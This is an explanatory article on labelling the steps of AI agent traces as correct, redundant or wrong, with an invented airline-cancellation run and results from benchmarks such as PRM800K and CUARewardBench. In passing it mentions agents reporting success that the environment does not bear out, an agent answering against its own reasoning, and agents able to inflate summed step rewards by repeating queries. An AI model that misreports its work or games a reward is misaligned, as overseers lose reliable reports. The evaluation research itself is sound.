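# Annotating agent reasoning traces: telling redundant steps from wrong ones, and rewriting the labelled data

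## Agent trajectories and the labels put on their steps

Annotating an agent trace means judging each step in the record of what an AI agent thought and did on a task. Researchers and developers do this to find where agents go wrong, to train models that score agents automatically, and to select records good enough to train new agents on. Some steps are plainly mistakes, while others contain no mistake but add nothing the task needed. Much recent work concerns how to tell redundant steps from wrong ones and what to do with each.

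### What an agent leaves behind

An agent is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that chooses its own next step. *Building effective agents*, a guide by the model developer Anthropic, contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of model calls beforehand. An agent gets a request and a set of tools, which are functions it can call, such as a web search or a database query. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. It repeats this until it finishes or reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of turns. In customer support, one of the guide's two main examples, the agent may look up an order and issue a refund itself.

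A trajectory, also called a "trace" or "transcript", is the complete record of one run on one task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses all three terms for everything in the run, including the reasoning, tool calls and intermediate results.

Many trajectories follow a pattern from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* prompts a language model to alternate between reasoning and acting. The agent writes a thought, or reasoning in ordinary language. It then takes an action, often a tool call, and the environment returns an observation, such as search results, an error message or a customer's reply. The agent may use a thought to break a task into parts, pull the relevant line out of a long observation or change the plan after something has failed.

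Yao and colleagues also formally distinguish thoughts from other actions. An ordinary agent picks from a set A of actions. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language, and a thought is a choice from L. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. It only lengthens the context, the text that the model reads before its next move, from c to (c, thought). A bad thought, unlike a bad action, can therefore do damage only through what the agent writes or does later.

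One thought, the action after it and the observation that comes back make up a step. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, write a trajectory of n steps as

T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), (t₂, a₂, r₂), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

where t is the thought, a the action and r the result, their word for the observation. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which deals with agents that analyse data, likewise treats the three parts as a single unit for scoring. Real logs don't always divide so neatly. In tasks with many small actions, Yao and colleagues let the model decide when a thought is worth writing, so some actions have none. Other systems have one agent hand work to another, which puts steps inside steps. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, built an annotation workbench partly because existing tools have no notion of a step or a delegation. An annotator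 who labels a delegation as one step and an annotator who labels every search inside it will get different data from the same run.

### An invented run in eight steps

In this invented run, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel flight FA-1003. Under the refund policy in the agent's instructions, customers get a full refund if they cancel within 24 hours of booking and a travel credit after that.

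| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the customer's account. | Look up the customer | Account found |
| 2 | I'll check FA-1002. | Query FA-1002 | Details of a different flight |
| 3 | The request is about FA-1003. | Query FA-1003 | Route, passenger, status "active" |
| 4 | I should look at FA-1003. | Query FA-1003 | The same details as in step 3 |
| 5 | The refund depends on dates, so I need the fare record. | Request the fare record | Network fault, no data |
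| 6 | The policy gives a full refund up to 24 hours before departure. I need the dates. | Request the fare record | Booked nine days ago, departs in five days |
| 7 | Rereading the policy: the 24 hours run from booking. I had that wrong, and the customer is due a credit. | Offer the credit | The customer accepts |
| 8 | The customer is due a credit and not a refund. | Cancel FA-1003 for a credit | Flight cancelled, credit issued |

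A redundant step contains no mistake but adds nothing the task needed. Step 4 is a clear example because nothing had changed since step 3. An erroneous step states something false, breaks a rule or moves the run away from success. The misreading in step 6 is an error of this kind. If the agent had acted on it, it would have promised the customer money that the airline does not owe.

Step 2 is less clear. The agent may have got the number wrong, or it may have wanted to check whether the customer had confused two bookings. In the second case, the query is an exploratory step, which an agent takes to find something out when the step's value is still uncertain. Nothing in the agent's thought shows which is true. Step 5 is difficult for a different reason, because the call was sensible and failed through no fault of the agent's.

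### Outcome labels and step labels

An outcome label is a single verdict on the whole run. Anthropic defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, which may differ from what the agent reports. An agent can end by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. For the invented run, a short program could check that FA-1003 is cancelled and that the customer has the credit. Both are true, so the run passes.

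An outcome label of "pass" covers every step in a run, including any repeated query or misread policy. A step label applies to only one step, so a successful run can contain steps labelled bad. Huang and colleagues give a real case, in which a coordinating agent and its workers answer a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The final answer is correct, so an outcome label records the run as a success. But the coordinator asks the same useless question twice, and a worker spends eight search cycles on it. Later another worker has to confirm that a man was an actor, reasons that he was a software engineer, and answers "yes" anyway.

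A failed run can also contain steps that deserve good labels. If the network had gone down permanently just before step 8, the invented run would have failed, but steps 1 to 7 would have been exactly as good or bad as they are now.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared supervising the reasoning steps with supervising only the final answer on school mathematics. They cared about steps because a wrong final answer is easy to filter out, but faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer is much harder to catch. With agents there is more at stake. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, point out that a model can often repair a slip in a derivation, whereas an agent may already have sent the email or deleted the file. Agents also have to learn by trying things, because they often don't know in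 advance what a tool will accept or a database contains. In mathematics every line either follows or does not, so a label scheme borrowed from it has no natural place for a reasonable attempt that fails.

### When the thought and the action deserve different labels

The thought in step 8 is redundant because it only repeats the conclusion of step 7, and removing it would take nothing away from the run. But the action in the same step is necessary, because it is the one thing the customer asked for.

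In step 6, by contrast, the thought is wrong but the action is sound. The agent misreads the policy by counting the 24 hours back from departure. But the fare record had failed to arrive in step 5, and an agent that had read the policy correctly would have needed the same dates.

Annotators can handle such cases by rating the reasoning and the action separately. The annotation tool Potato allows several ratings per action. Its guide shows a three-point scale from wrong to right for the action and a five-point scale from poor to excellent for the reasoning. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025), a study of agents that operate mobile phones, judges the reasoning and the executed action separately and sorts the combinations into four quadrants.

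Bouzenia and Pradel instead label the links between thoughts, actions and results. An action may be aligned or misaligned with the thought before it. A thought is redundant if it repeats the previous one without new insight, even in different words, as when "The bug seems to happen in function A" follows "The bug is in function A." An action that recurs unchanged is a repetition. A thought that draws the wrong conclusion from a result, such as "The bug was fixed" after an error message, is a misinterpretation.

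Under this scheme, step 4 is a repetition and the thought in step 8 is redundant. The scheme mostly misses the error in step 6, because the thought and action are aligned and the agent misread its instructions rather than a result. The error would appear only at step 7, as a contradiction between two consecutive thoughts. Labelling the links is therefore a good way to find incoherent reasoning, but it can miss coherent reasoning that starts from a false premise. Many schemes avoid these complications by allowing only one label per step, but then someone has to decide which part of the step determines the label.

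### Testing judges

Step labels have three main uses, and the simplest is as an answer key for automated judges. Human graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model grade the trajectory, but its grades need checking. In the benchmark of Fan and colleagues, a judge reads a task and a full run, then labels every step the agent took. The benchmark scores the judge against labels from human experts, who worked independently so that a statistic such as Cohen's kappa could measure their agreement. One score is the share of steps on which the judge and the experts match. Another records whether the judge found the same first error as the experts.

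That second score shows why the answer key has to label redundant steps separately from wrong ones. If the annotators accept step 2 as a harmless look, the first error in the flight run is step 6, where the agent misreads the policy. A scheme that counts redundancy as error moves the first error to step 4, which is only redundant, so a judge that correctly picks step 6 loses the point. If the scheme instead counts redundant steps as correct, a judge that never flags them can still get full marks.

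### Training process reward models

Researchers also use step labels to train automatic scorers. A process reward model scores individual steps, while an outcome reward model aims to predict whether the whole attempt succeeds. Uesato and colleagues trained both kinds to predict "correct" or "incorrect" after each step of a solution. In the outcome model's training data, every step of a solution had the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. Human annotators provided the process model's labels by judging whether the steps so far were correct.

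Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, set out the usual mathematics. The model reads the request and all steps up to step t and returns a score r between 0 and 1. If the label y is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one, training reduces the loss

−y log r − (1 − y) log(1 − r).

For a step labelled good, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30, so training pushes the score towards the label. Other process reward models first write a critique of the step and then score it. The labels can come from people, automatic checks or a mixture of both, and Zheng and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between fidelity and scale.

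Developers use the finished model to choose the best of several runs, to steer a search while the agent is still working, or to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and training makes the well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Scoring each step gives them more detailed feedback than scoring only the whole run. With one verdict on eight steps, developers can't tell which steps led to the result, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem.

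A two-valued label causes problems for redundant steps whether it marks them good or bad. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* notes that systems typically add up or average the step scores to score the run. If step 4 counts as good and the scores are added, an agent can raise its total by querying FA-1003 another five times. If step 4 counts as bad, the scorer may learn to punish every second look, including the rereading in step 7 that saved the run. The loss above accepts values of y between 0 and 1, so redundant steps can have a middle label, but only if the annotators have recorded which steps are redundant.

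*AgentPRM* (2025) scores each action by the estimated chance of eventual success after it is taken, rather than by whether the action is correct. It also accounts for how successive steps depend on each other. A redundant step such as step 4 should leave the estimate roughly unchanged, while a harmful mistake should lower it, even if both look like poor work in the trace.

### Choosing fine-tuning data

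Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to reproduce recorded examples. For agents the examples are trajectories, often from a stronger model. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on a family of research agents, gives the objective in a standard form. For each run, training minimises

−Σₜ log p(thoughtₜ, actionₜ | request, all steps before t).

For each step, the model receives the request and everything that happened before that step, and training makes the recorded thought and action more probable. Observations normally serve only as context and are excluded from the loss, which is called loss masking. This is because a model trained to produce them may learn to invent tool results, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026), however, argues for training on them too.

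This objective treats good and bad steps alike. A trajectory that passes the outcome check goes into the training set whole, so the model also learns to repeat the query in step 4 and misread the policy in step 6. The MiroThinker report lists repetitive content, malformed tool calls and failures to retry after an error among the noise in raw trajectories, even those from strong models. MiroThinker's developers clean the data with rules before training. Step labels let developers be more selective, keeping some steps and excluding, deleting or rewriting others.

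The right treatment depends on whether a step is redundant or wrong. Removing step 4 leaves a sensible trajectory with one fewer query. Removing step 6 also removes the fare record, so in step 7 the agent corrects a mistake that no longer appears in the trajectory, using dates that are missing too.

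## Four tests for telling a redundant step from a wrong one

In the flight run, step 4 is clearly redundant and the policy misreading in step 6 is clearly wrong, but annotators need a rule that also works on thousands of less obvious steps. The first test is whether the run would still succeed without the step, and the second is whether the step changed the chance of success. The third is how the step compares with the shortest correct path, and the fourth is whether other steps had already done the same work or later undid it. The four tests give conflicting results for half of the steps in the flight run.

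### Deletion

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant or Necessary?*, define redundancy by deletion. Let Z(τ) be 1 if trajectory τ completes the task and 0 if it does not, and let τᵗ be the same trajectory with step t removed and every other step unchanged. Step t is redundant if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τᵗ) = 1.

A step is necessary if removing it turns a successful run into a failed one. This test applies only to successful runs, and it cannot show that a step is wrong.

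In the comparison below, "every other step unchanged" means that the remaining actions stay the same and each step still has the information it relied on. The formula lacks this second condition, so the annotator has to add it. Without it, the phrase could mean only that the remaining actions are replayed against the airline's database. Lookups don't alter the database, so all of them could be removed, and the cancellation in step 8 would pass the outcome check on its own. Seven of the eight steps would then count as redundant, which is no use to an annotator.

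Hu and colleagues' annotators followed a guideline with four types of redundant step: a tool call that fails by accident, a duplicate of an earlier call, an "incorrect" call and an exploratory call.

### Change in the chance of success

Let pₜ be the probability that the agent will complete the task, given everything up to and including step t. The step changes that probability by

Δₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁.

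The step is correct if Δₜ is positive, wrong if it is negative and redundant if it is zero. This test also works on failed runs. *AgentPRM*, the scoring method described earlier, uses similar estimates.

Annotators can't observe pₜ directly, but they can estimate it by restarting the agent many times from just after step t and counting the successes. The estimates are noisy, so two of them will almost never be equal, and annotators have to choose how small a difference counts as "no change". With 16 restarts at each point and a true success rate of about 0.85, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.13. Reducing that to 0.02 takes about 640 restarts at each point. For an agent that sends emails or refunds money, every restart also needs a fresh copy of the environment.

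The probability also depends on which agent continues the run. A strong agent usually catches its own mistakes, so a real mistake may lower its chance of success so little that it falls inside the band and counts as redundant. Under a tight turn limit, a harmless repeated query counts as wrong because it uses up a turn the agent may need, which slightly lowers the chance of success.

### Distance from a shortest path

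Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, label the steps of coding agents by comparing them with an ideal solution. Their prompt tells a language model to work out a brief ideal path first and then to judge each step against it:

- A good step is "part of or necessary for the ideal shortest path".
- A harmful step "moves away from the path". The examples are wrong edits and irrelevant files.
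- An unnecessary step is "not harmful but not part of the path". The examples are redundant exploration and repeated actions.

One way to make this exact is to define dₜ as the smallest number of steps still needed after step t. A good step lowers d by one, an unnecessary step leaves it unchanged and a harmful step raises it. By this definition, opening an irrelevant file is only unnecessary, because the agent is no further from the goal than before, but it counts as harmful under the prompt. The prompt's rules also define a harmful step as one that "deviates from or worsens" the run relative to the path, which includes every unnecessary step, because they all deviate from the path.

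This overlap may partly explain why the model did poorly on the "unnecessary" label. Slinko and colleagues compared its labels with their own using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when the model finds most of the relevant steps and wrongly flags few others. The model scored 0.74 on good steps and 0.24 on unnecessary ones.

### Subsumption

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, look for overlap between steps. In a successful run, they count as redundant any action "whose effects are fully subsumed by earlier steps", such as rereading a file or applying the same patch again. An action that the agent later reverts or replaces is "trial-and-error". If Eₜ is the set of things that step t changed or revealed, the step is redundant when

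Eₜ ⊆ E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₜ₋₁.

An annotator can apply this test from the record alone, without rerunning anything or imagining an ideal solution. The hard part is deciding when two effects are the same. Running a test suite a second time gives new information if the agent has edited the code in between. Even a repeated flight query may be worthwhile if the flight's status could have changed.

*CRISP* (2026), a method for training agents that answer questions through long web searches, compares steps in the opposite direction, using a teacher model that works backward from the end of the run. The teacher drops a step if later steps it has already kept contain the same evidence more directly or more completely. Opening a page counts as stronger evidence than seeing it in a list of search results, so the teacher keeps a search step only if it contains necessary evidence that does not clearly appear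 later, or if it is the only step that points directly to evidence that later steps rely on.

When two queries are identical, a forward comparison keeps the first and a backward comparison normally keeps the second. In the flight run, this affects the quality of the training data because the thought in step 3 includes a reason for querying FA-1003 (the request is about that flight) and the thought in step 4 doesn't.

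### The flight run under all four tests

For the shortest-path column, the annotator imagines five actions: look up the customer, query FA-1003, get the fare record, offer the credit and cancel the flight. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | Deletion | Chance of success (invented) | Shortest path | Subsumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the customer | Necessary | 0.70 → 0.75: correct | Good | Not redundant |
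| 2. Query FA-1002 | Redundant | 0.75 → 0.75: redundant | Unnecessary | Not redundant |
| 3. Query FA-1003 | Redundant | 0.75 → 0.80: correct | Good | Not redundant |
| 4. Query FA-1003 again | Redundant | 0.80 → 0.80: redundant | Unnecessary | Redundant |
| 5. Request the fare record, network fault | Redundant | 0.80 → 0.76: wrong | Unnecessary | Redundant |
| 6. Misread the policy, get the fare record | Thought redundant, action necessary | 0.76 → 0.60: wrong | Thought harmful, action good | Thought trial-and-error, action not redundant |
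| 7. Correct the misreading, offer the credit | Necessary | 0.60 → 0.97: correct | Good | Not redundant |
| 8. Cancel for a credit | Necessary | 0.97 → 1.00: correct | Good | Not redundant |

Under the deletion test, both queries for FA-1003 are redundant, because the agent can get the flight details from either step 3 or step 4. But if both steps are deleted, the agent cancels a flight it never looked up. The problem is in Hu and colleagues' formula, which defines the redundant steps of a run as all those that pass the test individually. Their guideline avoids it by counting a call as a duplicate only if it matches a previous one. Annotators could also delete one step at a time and retest after each deletion, although the order would then decide which query is kept.

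The mistake in step 6 causes a more serious problem, because it gets the same label as the pointless query in step 4. The fare record has to stay, but the misread policy can be removed, since the agent reads the policy correctly in step 7 and the customer gets the same credit. The same thing will happen in most successful runs, because the agent either recovered from its mistakes or they didn't affect the outcome, so removing one rarely causes a failure.

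Deletion also gives misleading results when an agent repairs its own mistake. If the agent cancels the wrong flight and then restores it, the cancellation counts as redundant because the run would succeed without it, while the restoration counts as necessary because the run would fail without it. Deletion can help shorten a successful run, but it can't distinguish the run's errors from its redundant steps.

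Step 6 does count as wrong when judged by the chance of success, but so does step 5, where the agent made a sensible request and the network failed. The annotator could avoid mislabelling step 5 by estimating the chance after the agent chooses its action but before the result comes back. The verdict on step 6 also depends on the invented figures, which assume that the agent seldom rereads the policy. If the agent nearly always rereads it before offering money, getting the fare record may help more than the misreading hurts. The chance might then rise from 0.76 to 0.80, and step 6 would count as correct.

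Under the shortest-path test, step 3 is good only because the path the annotator imagined includes it. Another annotator could decide that the fare record contains all the dates the agent needs, leave the query out of the path, and mark step 3 unnecessary. Both paths end in a correct cancellation, and nothing in the task shows which is right.

The shortest-path test also penalises checking. Someone who imagines the ideal path already knows the answer, so the path they imagine has no checks in it. If the agent had reread the policy in step 7 and found that its first reading was right, the rereading would have counted as redundant. The annotation prompt in *ATTNPO* (2026), a method for shortening models' written reasoning, usually classes an extra check of correct reasoning as redundant. But an agent often can't tell that its reasoning is correct until it checks. If developers train an agent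 to skip every check that turned out to be unneeded, it may also skip the one that saved the flight run.

Subsumption puts step 4 and the mistake in step 6 into different categories without any estimates. But it misses step 2, because the details of FA-1002 were new to the agent, though useless. Its trial-and-error category also mixes careless mistakes with sensible attempts that didn't work, and it has no category for a mistake the agent never corrects.

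### What the agent knew and what turned out

If FA-1002 had turned out to be the flight the customer meant, step 2 would have been one of the most valuable steps in the run, even though its thought and action would have been the same. A test can judge a step by foresight, using only what the agent knew when it acted, or by hindsight, using what happened afterwards.

*LAMB* (2026), a study of agent memory, counts an action as redundant if, given past observations and the rules of the environment, it neither advances a pending subgoal nor resolves an uncertainty that matters to the task. The test uses only information available when the agent acted, so exploration isn't redundant just because a shorter route is visible in retrospect. This suits a study of memory, since an agent that searches the same drawer twice has probably forgotten what it found.

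On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, 16.4% of the LAMB agent's actions were redundant, compared with 34.1% for PABU, a rival method that keeps a written summary of the run. About 20% of PABU's actions were retries of actions that had recently failed. On ScienceWorld, PABU had the lower redundancy rate, 4.7% against 9.5%, but it completed 61.5% of tasks against LAMB's 83.5%. *LAMB* attributes PABU's lower rate to its stopping early on complex tasks, before redundant actions usually build up. A low redundancy rate is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

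The guideline in *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) has a separate "exploratory" label for reasonable attempts, meaning informative probes that are not part of the core successful path. Testing a plausible cause that turns out to be wrong is exploratory, as is a first failed command if the failure reveals something, such as a missing tool, and the agent adapts. Further attempts along the same branch without any real change are "noisy". An extra check can also be exploratory if it differs meaningfully from earlier ones and addresses an unresolved risk. Under the prompt in *ATTNPO*, the same check would usually be redundant if the reasoning was already right.

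Failures outside the agent's control need similar care. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores the quality of the agent's execution separately from whether the user got what they wanted, so an agent that meets a blocked website can do well on the first score and fail on the second. Step 5 in the flight run deserves a good score for execution. Under Hu and colleagues' guideline, it is redundant because the call failed. In failed runs, Li and colleagues label a setup step that fails for external reasons "incorrect" only if the agent could have avoided the problem.

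Li and colleagues use both foresight and hindsight in one prompt. They define an "incorrect" action as one that was wrong given the evidence available at the time, but they define an "unuseful" step partly as one that is "not leveraged later". If a coding agent sensibly checks a configuration file, finds nothing wrong and moves on, a strict judge could mark the check unuseful because no later step refers to it.

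Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, give a good reason to look ahead. Their agents click and type in ordinary software. The next screenshot often shows whether a click worked, but its purpose may become clear only several actions later. Their method therefore divides a run into groups of consecutive actions with the same subgoal, and a model judges each action with the rest of its group in view. It gives one label for execution (completed, partial, failed or uncertain) and another for contribution (milestone, useful-efficient, useful-inefficient, exploratory, redundant or harmful). A fixed table turns the two labels into an action score between 0 and 1. The final reward is

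action score × [0.1 + 0.9 × group score],

where the group score reflects whether the group achieved its subgoal and whether that subgoal helped with the task. A well-executed click in a pointless group thus earns little.

An annotator can use later steps to work out what an action was for without using them to judge whether it helped. In the flight run, the annotator can read the whole trace for clues about why the agent opened FA-1002, and then ask whether opening it was reasonable at step 2. This seems the better approach for training data, because the trained agent will also have to choose actions without knowing their outcomes. Judging an action by its outcome makes more sense when the only aim is to shorten a finished record.

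### How different schemes label an irrelevant action

Hu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to cancel a flight and calls a tool for checking mobile data usage. The call is plainly bad, but annotation schemes differ on how to classify it.

OpenCUA, an open-source project for training computer-using agents, uses a prompt to judge each step. Under this prompt, the call is redundant, as are clicks in irrelevant places and opening irrelevant applications. The label "incorrect" is mainly for actions that relate to the task but go wrong, such as a click that misses its target.

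In RedundancyBench, Hu and colleagues' benchmark, the call is an "incorrect step". But "incorrect" is one of their four types of redundancy, so the final label is again redundant. The same type covers calls that can't run properly, such as a request for a customer's details before the agent has asked for the customer's ID. "Incorrect" includes off-task calls in RedundancyBench but covers mainly on-task failures in the other scheme, so merging the two datasets by label name would mix the two kinds of call.

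Slinko and colleagues list irrelevant files as an example of harm. Li and colleagues instead count an irrelevant action as incorrect if it changed something and as at most unuseful if it only looked something up. This seems the most practical distinction for agents. An unneeded check of a customer's data usage wastes a turn, but someone has to fix an unneeded change to the customer's data plan.

Other schemes merge the two categories. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) pairs valid steps in logic problems with corrupted versions. One kind of corruption repeats a valid inference after its conclusion is established. The repeated step counts as an error because it adds no progress, even though the inference may be true. *ATTNPO* does the reverse and classes a step with incorrect statements as redundant if it brings no effective progress. Each choice fits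 its purpose, because a repeated line of proof should not earn extra credit, and someone shortening a text only needs to know which passages can go. But a model can't learn to tell an error from a repetition from either set of labels.

### CUARewardBench and the decision to leave redundant actions out

*CUARewardBench* tests how well models judge agents that operate a computer through its screen. It mostly avoids the problem of redundancy by leaving redundant actions out. For its step-level test, experts labelled 346 key actions as good or bad instead of labelling every step. They also labelled 272 whole trajectories as successes or failures. The trajectories cover ten categories of software and come from seven agents, which completed between 25.9% and 50.8% of their tasks.

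The developers largely excluded redundant actions because these actions do less harm than wrong ones and are harder to identify reliably. The first reason is sound for a single action, since a redundant click only takes a moment while a wrong one can overwrite a file. It is weaker when redundant actions accumulate, because an agent can use up its whole turn limit on steps that are individually harmless. Li and colleagues include unproductive looping among the types of error that lead to failed runs. The flight run is consistent with the second reason, because step 4 is the only step that all four tests mark as redundant or unnecessary.

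The benchmark reports four rates for each judge. Precision is the share of its "good" verdicts that are right, and negative predictive value is the share of its "bad" verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of good actions it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad actions it rejects. The benchmark's developers prioritize precision and negative predictive value because false rewards damage training directly, while collecting more runs can make up for missing verdicts.

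The published rates imply roughly 180 good actions and 165 bad ones, so a judge that called every action good would be right about 53% of the time. The best single judge in the developers' own tests, GLM-4.5V, was right on 67.9% of actions and 82.0% of whole trajectories. Shang and colleagues report 77.7% on actions for GPT-5 and 81.2% for their own method, which uses the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B. Their method's accuracy fell to 75.4% when they treated the whole run as one group and to 73.4% when they cut it into fixed windows of five screenshots.

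*CUARewardBench* also examines 53 wrong verdicts that GLM-4.5V gave on whole trajectories. Nineteen came from bad reasoning about what the model had seen, 16 from misread screenshots, and eight from too little knowledge of the software. In one of these eight, the task was to enlarge the text on the screen, but the agent magnified the entire screen. GLM-4.5V accepted this because it didn't distinguish between the two settings.

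To get more reliable verdicts, the developers combined three judgments from different models and prompts and kept a verdict only if all three agreed. On actions, this raised precision to 81.7% and negative predictive value to 85.1%. But the combined judge accepted only 48.9% of the good actions and flagged 24.4% of the bad ones, which implies it gave no verdict on more than half of the actions. The developers did not test whether the added reliability is worth the lost verdicts in actual training.

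The benchmark also provides a rough experiment on hindsight, because it uses two prompts for judging actions. The OpenCUA prompt shows the judge only the run up to and including the result of the action. A prompt called SE-WSM shows the complete run. Shang and colleagues give results for two newer models under both prompts:

| Judge | What it sees | Good actions accepted | Bad actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
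| GPT-5 | Run so far | 92.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 | Complete run | 64.8% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Run so far | 95.1% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Complete run | 69.8% | 72.0% |

When shown the complete run, both models caught many more bad actions but also rejected many more good ones. The developers attribute this to some bad actions looking reasonable until their consequences appear. However, the prompts also differ in other ways. Under SE-WSM, the judge must also assess whether the agent followed an efficient plan, and must identify the first mistake even if the execution is only "sub-optimal". That wording could make a judge harsher regardless of how much of the run it sees.

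*SeekJudge* (2026) instead uses its own benchmark, CUAStepBench, in which people labelled every step as correct or not. Only about 500 of the roughly 5,000 labels mark errors. Shang and colleagues' method had the best F1 score in the comparison for finding those errors, but that score was only 0.40, and only 31% of the steps the method flagged were wrong.

Precision is that low mostly because errors are rare. The figures imply that the method wrongly flagged about 14% of the correct steps, not much more than the 11.5% of good actions it rejected on *CUARewardBench*. The share of errors it missed rose more, from 27% to 43%. Some of the steps that people pick out as key errors are probably easier to spot.

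Labelling every step doesn't solve the redundancy problem either. CUAStepBench has only two labels, so its annotators had to mark each redundant step as "correct" or "incorrect".

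## Labelling each step as correct, neutral or wrong

A third label, neutral, lets annotators mark a redundant step as neither correct nor wrong. The idea comes from work on mathematics problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 step labels that OpenAI collected to train a process reward model. A version of GPT-4 wrote 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems, one step per line, and human labellers marked the steps positive, neutral or negative. Fan and colleagues later built their benchmark for agents around three similar labels.

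### Two definitions of "neutral" in PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues define the neutral label twice, and the definitions don't match. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous. It may be "subtly misleading", or a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In the appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative.

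The main text uses "neutral" for steps that leave the labeller in doubt, while the appendix uses it for steps that make no progress. For example, an opening step that restates the problem is neutral under the appendix, but it looks positive under the main text because it is correct and reasonable. A subtly misleading step is neutral under the main text but probably negative under the appendix, since few people would call it reasonable.

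In practice, labellers did use the neutral label (0) for steps that made no progress. In one solution in the dataset, the first line states the goal of finding the largest integer that divides both 20! and 200,000, and the second proposes factoring both numbers. Both lines are labelled 0. The third line is labelled −1 because it gives 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000.

Under OpenAI's instructions to labellers, a step's label can also depend on how many similar steps came before it. To find the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a solver might work out 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on. These lines are positive at first because they help reveal that the last digits repeat. Somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰ they become neutral, because the solver is stalling instead of pointing out the pattern. Going round in circles is negative. A sensible attempt in the wrong direction can still be positive if the dead end wasn't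 immediately obvious, since OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from such attempts.

### Why the first phase stalled

In the first phase of the project, the model proposed several candidates for the next step and the labeller rated each one. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. If all the candidates were negative, the labeller could write a step instead.

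Under this procedure, a solution could always continue from a neutral step, however many had come before it, so it could keep adding true statements without making progress. Lightman and colleagues report that many solutions got stuck in endless sequences of neutral steps, while others contained negative steps that needed constant human supervision. Labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions, and the phase produced only about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the dataset.

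In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions before labelling began, so a run of neutral steps could last no longer than the solution. The labeller stopped at the first negative step. When choosing solutions to show, the researchers favoured those that reached a wrong answer but scored highly with their current reward model. The share of solutions with a correct final answer fell from 85.1% to 13.2%, although 74.1% of the labelled steps were still correct.

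Stopping at the first negative step limited the labelling work and simplified the comparison with outcome labels. But it also means a model can learn almost nothing from PRM800K about sound steps that come after a mistake.

New labellers had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. As Lightman and colleagues describe them, these questions tested whether labellers caught the steps that researchers had marked as incorrect, so a labeller who constantly confused neutral with positive could apparently have passed.

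### Redundancy or doubt?

Later researchers have read the neutral label in both ways. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) treats it as a way to defer the annotator's uncertainty in borderline cases. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, treat it as redundancy, meaning that a step is correct but makes no progress. They trained scorers on PRM800K to predict the probability of each label, and computed two scores for every step:

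validity = p(positive) + p(neutral)

redundancy = p(neutral).

A step with probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 for positive, neutral and negative would have a validity of 0.95 and a redundancy of 0.70, so it is almost certainly correct and probably unnecessary. But if labellers often choose neutral when they are unsure, redundancy will also be high for steps that merely confused them.

The scorers detected wrong steps much more reliably than redundant ones. Xia and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a scorer ranks a random faulty step as worse than a random sound one, so guessing gives 50%. For single steps, the best AUC was 92.8% on wrong steps but only 72.2% on redundant ones. The redundancy test should have been easier, because its solutions came from PRM800K's own test set, while the solutions with wrong steps came from other models with a different style. A scorer trained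 on a dataset with only two labels reached 53.0% on redundant steps, barely better than guessing.

Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the ambiguity of redundancy. The two definitions in PRM800K may have added to the difference, because a scorer can't learn a single concept from labels that mix lack of progress with doubt.

How neutral steps are counted hardly matters when choosing between finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues used a reward model to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, scoring each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were positive. The model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time when neutral counted as positive and 77.4% when it counted as negative, a difference of four problems. When they used the lowest step score instead of the product, counting neutral as negative did better by one problem. One likely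 reason for the small differences is that right and wrong solutions to the same problem contain similar amounts of padding, so penalising it doesn't change their ranking much. The result therefore can't show whether labellers used "neutral" consistently.

### The three labels for agents

For their benchmark, Fan and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of four existing test sets. HotpotQA and GAIA contain questions that require research, with GAIA's being harder and needing more steps. BFCL tests tool calls over several turns. τ²-Bench simulates customer service under a written policy, much like the flight run. Five models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, attempted all 200 tasks, which gave 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 agent steps. A step is one message from the agent and may contain reasoning, a tool call or a reply to the user.

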